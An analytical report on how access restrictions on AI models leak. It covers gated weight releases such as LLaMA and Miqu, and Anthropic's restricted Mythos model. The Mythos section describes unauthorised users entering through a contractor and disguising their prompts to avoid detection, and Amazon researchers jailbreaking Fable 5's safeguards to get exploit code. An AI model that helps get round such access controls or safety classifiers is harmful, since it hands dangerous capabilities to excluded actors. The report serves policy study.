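# How well restrictions on AI models, weights and datasets hold in practice

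## What the restrictions are and how leakage is measured

Developers and governments restrict artificial intelligence by deciding who may download a model, send it requests, obtain its training data or buy the chips that run it. Some of these restrictions are meant to protect a business, some to comply with the law, and some to keep abilities such as finding security holes in software away from people who would misuse them. A restriction leaks when someone it excludes gets access anyway. How bad a leak is depends mainly on what the restriction controls.

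### Weights, APIs and datasets

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples from a dataset (such as text, images, recordings or medical scans) through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch until the outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the finished file and a powerful enough computer has nearly everything they need to run the model, and they can also alter it without asking the developer.

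Most people use an AI model through a website or by writing software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface). The model stays on its provider's servers, and users receive only its answers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which a developer can let others use while keeping the information. Datasets mostly can't be shared as tools, because a researcher who wants to train on a collection of photographs usually needs the photographs themselves. The owner of a dataset is therefore normally choosing who gets a copy.

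*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the standard classification of the options. It sorts the ways developers released generative models between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from most closed to most open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The second is staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The next three are hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, and downloadable weights. The sixth is full openness, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice, which a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a similar scale with seven levels.

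The step from API to download is far bigger than the others on the gradient. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy.

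### Six kinds of restriction

Gated release means letting people download weights or data only if they apply or accept terms. These gates are often easy to pass. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models and datasets. According to its *Gated datasets* page, a dataset's owner can require users to share their contact information and accept terms and conditions. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* states that gated collections approve requests automatically by default, so the owner gets a record of users, but anyone who agrees to share their contact details gets access.

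Under a regional block, a provider refuses to serve users in named countries, or users owned by companies from those countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reports that firms from China and other blocked places were still using Anthropic's services, including through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore extended its block to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates.

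An identity check requires customers to prove who they are. Some checks require only a phone number or a payment card. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a stricter check, in which an individual needs a physical government photo document and may have to take a live selfie. Somebody signing up for an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs are not accepted. Only some users face the check, for instance when they try to use certain capabilities. The check establishes who opened the account but doesn't show who uses it afterwards.

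Some providers admit only selected customers. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began offering Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, it limited access to "an initial allow-list of organizations" (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Access to the current version is somewhat broader. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page invites security teams and life scientists to apply through verification programmes.

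All four of these are based on a provider's own terms. An export control is a law by which a government forbids supplying certain goods, software or knowledge to named countries or people without a licence. In AI, export controls have mostly covered chips, though in June 2026 the United States imposed one on two hosted models. Withdrawal is the removal of a previously available model or dataset, whether the developer, the hosting site or a government wanted it removed.

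### Access that a host can revoke, and copies that nobody can recall

Revocation can cut off every customer, as it did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government first allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, and that by 1 July both models were available again to their intended users.

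If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped new downloads from official sites but very little else. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count this among the distinctive properties of open models. A developer working with the hosting sites can prevent further access, but people who already have copies can keep and redistribute them. Shevlane had earlier distinguished two problems: the giver of information cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on to people the giver would have refused. Gating a download does nothing about the first problem and little about the second, which is why Solaiman calls it "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share things with each other, and the releasing organisation cannot see when an approved user sends the file to an unapproved one. The standard example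 is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked beyond its approved users in March 2023. Solaiman still thinks such gates are worth having because they add some friction.

Restricting a model by hosting it also has limits. Shutting the model off cuts off every user, so Anthropic had to lock out Americans too in order to obey an order about foreign nationals. To cut off one offender, a provider must first identify the offender's account. Users can also distill a hosted model, which means training another model on its outputs to give that model some of the same abilities. If the provider bans the account afterwards, it still can't take those outputs back.

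### Five measures of leakage

The most obvious measure is the share of excluded people who get through, but it is also the one people most often get wrong, because it needs a denominator: the number of people excluded. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers, the unauthorised middlemen who sell access to a provider's model (the paper's term is "shadow APIs"). Among 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 research conferences, it found 92 projects that used language models through an API, of which 21, or about 23%, had gone through at least one reseller. The 92 include projects whose authors could have bought official access, and they leave out every excluded researcher who never managed to get in or never tried. The share of excluded people who used a reseller could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

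Time to the first leak runs from the start of the restriction to the moment an excluded person gains access. For anything copyable, this may be the most important of the five measures, since one leaked copy can supply everyone else. Solaiman records that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service ahead of a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days. Times like this are upper bounds, because a file may circulate privately before anyone notices. The first leak matters much less for hosted access, where it may be only one person using a friend's account.

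The third measure is the price of unauthorised access compared with the official price. A premium shows that the restriction makes access more expensive for those who evade it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smuggled AI chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Resold access to language models tends to cost less than the official service, which may seem to show that the restriction has failed completely.

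Any account of a leak needs to cover the quality of the access as well as its price. Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to official services and to three popular resellers. On a set of medical examination questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. In a fingerprinting test, which compares a model's characteristic responses with those of known models, 11 of the 24 reseller connections failed. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, and a poor score can have causes other than a swapped model, so a failure doesn't prove fraud in each case. Still, some of the people counted as having got past a regional block may never have reached the model behind it.

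Finally, leaks differ in reversibility, meaning whether the party that imposed the restriction can end the unauthorised access after discovering it. A provider can close an account in seconds, but a smuggled chip keeps working unless somebody seizes it, and leaked weights or data cannot be recalled.

### Estimating what nobody saw

Leaks that come to light do so because someone boasted, got caught or put a file where strangers could find it. The person who gets round a restriction and keeps quiet leaves no record. (Neither does the person who ran into the restriction and gave up, so its successes are hard to count as well.) Anyone who wants a total has to infer the unseen part, and the simplest way of doing that is a short formula:

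true total = observed cases × share of reports that are accurate ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all violations that investigators or journalists ever discover. Suppose they have documented 100 cases, all real, and the detection rate is 25%. The true total is then 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400, of which 300 remain undiscovered. If one in five of the documented cases is mistaken, the total drops to 80 ÷ 0.25 = 320.

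Epoch AI applied this logic to chip smuggling, with a median of 80% for accuracy and about 25% for detection. Its range for detection is very wide, at 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. For the toy example, those values give the following totals.

| Detection rate | Total if all 100 reports are accurate | Total if 80 are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 |
| 25% | 400 | 320 |
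| 60% | 167 | 133 |
| 80% | 125 | 100 |

The bottom two rows show that the mismatch between text and footnote hardly matters. Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from the low end of the range of detection rates, which also makes it risky to use an average rate. If the detection rate is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, the average rate of 25% gives a total of 400, but the two possible totals are 1,000 and 250, which average 625.

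Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI took its 25% figure from other kinds of concealment, chiefly tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where the rate is 33%. It defends a fairly high figure on the ground that catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is plausible for a trading company with invoices but much less so for a researcher who once sent a file to a friend, so applying the figure to another kind of leak requires an argument.

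The accuracy term is no easier to measure. Statisticians met the same difficulty when they estimated the size of hidden populations, such as drug users, by asking people how many members of the group they know. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) shows that an estimate can be corrected for false reports if the share of reports that are true is known, but notes that there is no known practical way to find that share. The direct approach would be to interview everyone a respondent named.

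A second set of records can sometimes get around both unknowns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* pages compare customs data from both ends of one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Few restrictions on software produce comparable records.

### Casual and determined users

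Casual users give up when a page won't load, but determined users will spend time or money, or take legal risks, to get past it. One example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. According to Shevlane, users either got nothing out of the model or found substitute code online and got it fully working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that when hosting sites take down a model, the removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still get a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

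People who try to get around restrictions also differ in how determined they are. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a security firm's summary of a study it wrote with the research institute RAND, grades attackers on the weights from opportunistic criminals up to well-funded state operations, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker. Ordinary restrictions need a similar grading. A regional block that turns away 95 of every 100 curious individuals has done well if the aim was to reduce casual use, but it has failed if the aim was to deny the model to one rival company and that company got through. Companies have means that individuals lack, as the subsidiaries in Anthropic's 2025 announcement showed, and states have even more. An identity check that relies on government documents will stop many people, but it is weak against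 a government, which issues the documents.

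## LLaMA and other weights given only to approved users

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories, with Meta deciding each application case by case. Meta said it restricted access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It released the weights because few researchers could afford to train or run such models, so few could study why they produce biased, toxic or invented text.

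### Seven days

Access to LLaMA's weights stayed limited to approved users for a week. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on an anonymous message board, CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to delete. CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public.

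By the measures in the previous section, the leak was about as complete as possible. The copy was free and contained the same weights that approved researchers had, and Meta could not recall it. Running the models took hardware, though less than their size suggests. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, one user ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro.

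Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The statement leaves it unclear whether the leaker was a genuine researcher or had posed as one to get approved. Meta also sent takedown requests to sites where people had uploaded copies. The code-sharing site GitHub forwarded one to a user, whose repository then went offline, and the head of Hugging Face warned users against uploading the weights.

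Three months later, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them passing the files on.

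The senators evidently didn't have those facts, so they inferred thin vetting mostly from the fact that the model leaked within days. That doesn't quite follow, because a real researcher who passed a strict check could also have leaked the file. The senators' better question, later in the same letter, was whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API or in a sandbox (a closed environment on Meta's own machines). Either would have let outsiders study the model without giving them the file.

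### Why the number of recipients matters

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, wrote that the LLaMA weights had "predictably" leaked. Some simple arithmetic supports the word.

Suppose a developer gives a file to n people, and each of them leaks it with probability p, regardless of what the others do. One recipient keeps the file private with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n recipients keep it private with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is:

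1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of a leak is about 63%.

| Chance that a given recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
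| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each of n recipients independently has a small probability p of leaking the weights, the risk of at least one leak depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of leakers. A developer who admits ten times as many people needs each of them to be a tenth as likely to leak to keep the risk the same. To hold the risk under 10% with 1,000 recipients, p would have to be below roughly one in 9,500, and it is hard to see how an application form could establish that about anyone.

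Recipients are not independent, because some factors change p for all of them at once. If the developer hides a different mark in each copy, it can trace a leaked file to the person who received it, and the fear of discovery lowers p. The prospect of a lawsuit or a lost job also lowers p, while a model's fame or a campaign to "free" it can raise p.

Shared influences of this kind make leaks more likely to happen together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the mood among 1,000 recipients leads each to leak with probability 0.2%, and a 50% chance that none would leak. The average probability per recipient is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak drops from 63% to about 43%, which is a real improvement but still far from secure.

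Another assumption is that every recipient is equally likely to leak. If ten of the 1,000 recipients would each leak with probability 10% and the other 990 never would, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak is about 65%. Vetting could then in principle prevent leaks by turning away those ten people. In practice, this depends on whether their applications differ from the others, and an institutional email address is little help in identifying them.

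The formula is also easy to misapply, because n is the number of people who can access the file, and a developer may only know how many approvals it granted. One approval can give dozens of employees at a company access, and n does not include people who break into a company's systems.

### Other leaks of restricted weights

The image generator SDXL 0.9 is the closest parallel to LLaMA. Stability AI announced it in late June 2023 and promised an open release in mid-July, so access only had to stay restricted for about four weeks. Researchers applied with an academic email address, and Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* also covered an applicant's employer if the applicant signed on its behalf. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, told its users that the model had leaked to torrent sites before the general release, which was due on 18 July. Some testers and community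 creators also had early access, so academics were not the only possible source of the leak.

The first Stable Diffusion had leaked in much the same way the year before. From 10 August 2022, Stability AI gave the weights to researchers who applied, and on 22 August it released them to everyone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the misuse of a leaked copy to 17 August, so the weights leaked within about a week, sooner than the 12 days Solaiman gives.

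Mistral, a French AI developer, gave its weights to far fewer recipients. On about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model named Miqu, and people who tried it noticed that it behaved like a Mistral model and scored unusually well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, VentureBeat reported. Mensch said the leaked model's main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The customer therefore had the file for at most about four months before the leak.

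The Miqu leak is evidence against relying on tracing to keep recipients honest, because the leaked copy carried a watermark. The employee either didn't know about it or didn't care. Mensch knew what kind of customer was responsible, though he did not say whether he had learned this from the watermark. Mistral made no visible attempt to get the model taken down, and Mensch only suggested to the uploader that they "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* says the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had openly released, in most early community tests.

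NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and images, had not approved anyone to receive the weights of its image model. Intruders stole the model in October 2022, within a week of its launch.

| Model | Who was allowed access | Time to known leak | Open release already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Approved researchers | At most about a week | Yes |
| NovelAI (2022) | Subscribers, through a hosted service | Under a week | No |
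| LLaMA (2023) | Approved researchers | 7 days | No |
| SDXL 0.9 (2023) | Approved researchers and early testers | Under 4 weeks | Yes |
| Miqu (2024) | A few early customers | At most about 4 months | No |

The model with the fewest outside recipients may have stayed private longest, as the formula would predict, but five cases are too few to establish much. All five are also leaks. Gated models that stay private don't get reported, so we can't use this list to estimate how often gated models leak, only how quickly the leaks happen when they do.

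A smaller leak in 2025 revealed OpenAI's gpt-oss models before their release. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* described a leaked configuration file and screenshots of model pages belonging to accounts with OpenAI team members. The pages soon disappeared, and OpenAI published its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) with the official release on 5 August. Since OpenAI was about to give the weights to everyone, the leak did little more than spoil the surprise.

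### What gates on Hugging Face ask for now

Most access restrictions today are much weaker than LLaMA's were. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the automatic approval used for collections is also the default for single models, and it requires only a username and email address. Developers can add questions about a user's company, country or purpose, and a checkbox for users to promise noncommercial use. They can also review each request by hand, or block users whose internet address appears to be in the European Union.

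A developer can later reject somebody it had approved, but this stops only further downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, when an organisation groups its models together, one approval gives access to everything in the group, including models added later. This is convenient for researchers, but a single mistaken approval can release several models.

Manual review can be quick and cursory. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells readers who request Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, to expect an approval email within one working day. Meta evidently did not respond to the leak by making approval harder to get. It does still refuse some applicants. In a forum post titled *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user at a Chinese university asks Meta to reopen a rejected application for one of its image models and says the model was for noncommercial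 research on robots. The post gives no reason for the refusal, and one complaint can't show how often refusals happen.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured how common gating is, using Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day, and annotators classified 2,875 of the most popular models. Gated models made up over 3.6% of downloads. In 2025, about 2.4% of downloads were of models that only required users to accept conditions, and 1.2% were of models that also required them to share information.

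The paper describes gating as on the rise. This is true over the whole period, since both figures were 0.0% up to 2022, but the lighter kind reached 3.3% in 2024 and then fell back. Gating may also matter more than a few percent of downloads suggests, because it covers some of the best-known models, including Meta's Llama series.

A gate covers only one page, which limits it more than the email form does. Hugging Face leaves new model pages ungated by default, so a copy that someone uploads elsewhere on the site has a gate only if the uploader adds one. People routinely use such copies of open models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other developers' models, often compressing them to run on cheaper machines, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A repackaged version of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025.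 Many licences allow repackaging, so not all of these downloads are evasion, but they make the developer's list of approved users a poor guide to who has the model.

### Models that developers tried to take back

Users can also undo a withdrawal by re-uploading the weights. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published a language model called WizardLM-2 and removed it about a day later, saying it had skipped a required toxicity test. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online. The team had released the main versions under a permissive licence that allowed this, so Microsoft had a weaker legal basis for stopping them than Meta had in 2023.

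A day of open downloads was enough, and there is no reason to think WizardLM-2 was unusual in this. The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, describes the same persistence among models whose safety training users have stripped out: once other accounts hold compressed copies, removing the original doesn't remove the model. (Withdrawn datasets have a similar history.)

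### Is a leaky gate still worth having?

Defenders of gating can accept nearly all of this, because they need the gate only to slow the spread of a model, deter casual users and give the developer a legal claim against people who break the terms.

Limiting weights to approved users delayed wider access only briefly. LLaMA's weights leaked after a week, and SDXL 0.9 leaked before a public release planned for less than a month later. Such a delay could be useful if the developer used it to, for example, warn the people a model might harm, but it doesn't help with some harms. According to the AI Incident Database, people reportedly used the leaked Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes of celebrities, so the abuse began before the public release.

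Any access restriction also protects a model or technique for only a limited time, because others may build an equivalent. Seger and colleagues give the example of a Google technique for generating images in a copied style. Google withheld the code, citing the risk of misuse, but one person reproduced the technique for Stable Diffusion in 11 days and published it. Whole models take longer to match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, which suggests that even perfect restrictions on a leading model would often protect its abilities for months rather than years.

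There is a stronger case that restrictions deter casual users. After SDXL leaked, Civitai had a copy of the model on its site but refused to make it available until Stability AI gave permission. It also warned that malicious files were circulating under the model's name. Someone who just wanted to make pictures had good reason to wait for the official version.

Requiring approval for access mostly deters people the developer isn't worried about. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, made this point to CyberScoop days after the LLaMA leak. He said Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. This is a little harsh, since having fewer casual users also means less casual abuse, but he seems right about who was kept out.

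Legal claims work against anyone who can be identified and reached and has something to lose, but they achieve less against anonymous individuals. GitHub acted on Meta's notice, and a company that wanted to sell a product built on LLaMA would have had to explain where it got the weights and under what licence. But when Anlatan, which owns NovelAI, complained to GitHub about a user who was distributing its model and code, it noted that this was the second time it had caught the same person. The torrents also had no host to which a notice could be sent.

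Restrictions are even harder to enforce against states. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that licence terms offer little security once weights are public. It proposes limiting downloads of the riskiest useful models to researchers with verified credentials, and letting others experiment in environments that never expose the weights. Those environments would avoid the problem with LLaMA's restricted release, because users would have no weights to leak. The downloads would repeat Meta's 2023 arrangement with better vetting, and would probably have to be limited to very few recipients to be much more secure.

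## Claude Mythos, a model offered only to selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software use a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, without giving them the weights. This was roughly what the senators had asked Meta about. A few people outside the group reportedly gained access to the model on the first day.

### Why Anthropic limited access

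Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that in tests it reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a working demonstration on the first attempt 83.1% of the time.

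Defenders and attackers both want this ability, so Anthropic gave it to defenders first to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release comparable models in 6 to 18 months. The restriction therefore only had to hold for a while. Eleven large companies joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage.

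No rule required Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Mythos, and the company was free to loosen the restriction when it saw fit. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its report on the model's tests and risks, that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk.

The partners used the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Unlike the researchers Meta approved for LLaMA, they never held a copy of the model. An intruder who gained access would therefore keep only its answers, though those could include working exploits.

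### The unauthorised users

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. This access came faster than any of the weight leaks described above.

Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. This is good evidence that the group had access to the model, but much weaker evidence about what the group did with it.

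Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the Bloomberg story, which gives the source's account. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models, and the group got in partly through that person's access. The members wanted to play with new models. They avoided cybersecurity prompts and built things like simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice them. They could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to Mythos.

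Anthropic confirmed far less than Bloomberg reported. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, meaning an outside supplier's computer systems. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The date, the size of the group and the claim that the prompts were harmless all come from Bloomberg's reporting, and the source for the claim about the prompts had an obvious reason to make it.

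The group could use the model, but there is no sign that it obtained the weights. If the safeguards allowed, that use included the hacking abilities that were the reason for the restriction.

The group had access for at least two weeks. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) was still repeating Bloomberg's report that the group had access. Anthropic has presumably closed the route since, but there appears to be no public account of when or how, or of what its investigation found. Anthropic's April statement reads as though the company learned of the group from the press.

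### What one breach can show

More people than those at the selected organisations could evidently reach the model. The contractor did evaluation work on Anthropic's models, so the access seems to have come through one of Anthropic's suppliers rather than a company invited to use Mythos. Stricter vetting of the invited companies would not have prevented it. Those companies also have their own contractors, each of which slightly increases the number of people who could reach the model.

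Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. This roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in the project. By the calculation used for LLaMA's recipients, it would also roughly quadruple the expected number of leaks, unless the requirements make each organisation less likely to leak.

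One known breach among 50 organisations does not establish a leak rate of 2%, because the 50 excludes suppliers and the count includes only breaches that somebody revealed. This breach came to light because people in the group showed it to a journalist, whereas an intelligence service would have kept it secret.

Even if every breach became public, a single one like April's would be weak evidence of how often breaches happen. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, seeing exactly one is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 breaches in a period of that length.

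The group's small size is more informative. Any number of strangers can download weights from a torrent at no risk to the person who posted it, but each extra user of a hosted model adds traffic that the host might notice. People who have found a way to use a hosted model therefore have a reason not to share their access widely.

### The withdrawal in June

On 9 June Anthropic released the next version in two forms, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for the existing partners. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When they block a request about hacking, an older model answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards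 sufficient.

Anyone could now use the model, and the restriction covered only some of its abilities. This created a second way round the restriction, because an ordinary customer could try to jailbreak Fable 5 by wording requests so that the safeguards failed to catch them.

Amazon's researchers managed a version of this within days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited several outlets' reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. The export-control order arrived the next day. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

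Anthropic blocked Americans as well as foreign nationals because it could not reliably check nationality in real time and, by its account, had only about 90 minutes to comply.

Whether the jailbreak justified this is disputed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, foreigners could still get this capability from other models despite the order. However, Anthropic is hardly neutral, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish its order.

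Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan traced this claim to unnamed sources who did not explain the evidence, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with the company, so the suspicion can't count as a second documented leak. Anthropic bars use from China, though some people there get round the ban.

The order did not affect the original restricted model. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that the technology company Cisco and the security firm Dragos still had access to Mythos Preview while the newer models were unavailable. Enisa, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join the programme but then learned that it would not get access.

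Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### Limited access compared with withdrawal

| | Limited access (Mythos Preview) | Withdrawal (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|
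| Who went without | Everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Everyone |
| For how long | 63 days, until Fable 5 came out | 19 days for Fable 5, at least 14 for Mythos 5 |
| Known leakage | A handful of people for at least two weeks | None |
| Defensive work meanwhile | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by early June | None with these two models |

Withdrawal wins easily on leakage, since switching off a hosted model shuts out intruders along with everyone else.

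The harms are harder to compare. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Nolan quoted British and French politicians who were alarmed that the US government could cut off a service their countries relied on, and one British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. But the model had been out for three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The larger loss was probably confidence that American models would remain available.

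Limited access kept a comparable model from almost as many people for more than three times as long. This is easy to overlook because people outside the list never had the model in the first place. The restriction hurt security firms that Anthropic didn't pick. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how a firm's competitive position had come to depend partly on whether an AI company let it use the best models.

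On the known facts, limiting access was the better choice. Some hobbyists gained unauthorised access, but the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, although finding a flaw does not mean it has been fixed. This judgement would change if a criminal group had also gained access undetected.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a second example of limited access. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that this time the US government had asked the company to limit the rollout to vetted partners. The request came before a general release, so customers had to wait for the model but did not lose one they were already using. That is much milder for lawful users than an overnight shutdown, and it avoids having to sort customers worldwide by nationality in an hour and a half.

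### Access by application

Over the rest of the year Anthropic replaced its invitation list with a graded system. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) treats direct access as the riskiest kind, because users who can write prompts can try to steer the model towards harm. Business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not prompt it themselves. Someone who took over such an account would get much less than the April group had, although a list of flaws in a company's software would still be valuable to an attacker.

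In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply, and moved the original partners into one of them. Since November it has still offered two versions of one model. Fable 5.2 is generally available with its safeguards on, and security teams and life scientists must pass vetting to use Mythos 5.2. Price is not much of a barrier. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) once their free credits ran out, and Anthropic now charges from $8 for Mythos 5.2.

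Vetting establishes who an applicant is, but the April breach involved someone who already had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's models. The main protection against that kind of leak is monitoring what users do. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring. For now, it exempts some approved security customers who already had agreements under which it stores none of their data. If an outsider got in through one of these customers, Anthropic would have less data to investigate with.

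## Thefts from companies that store or run models

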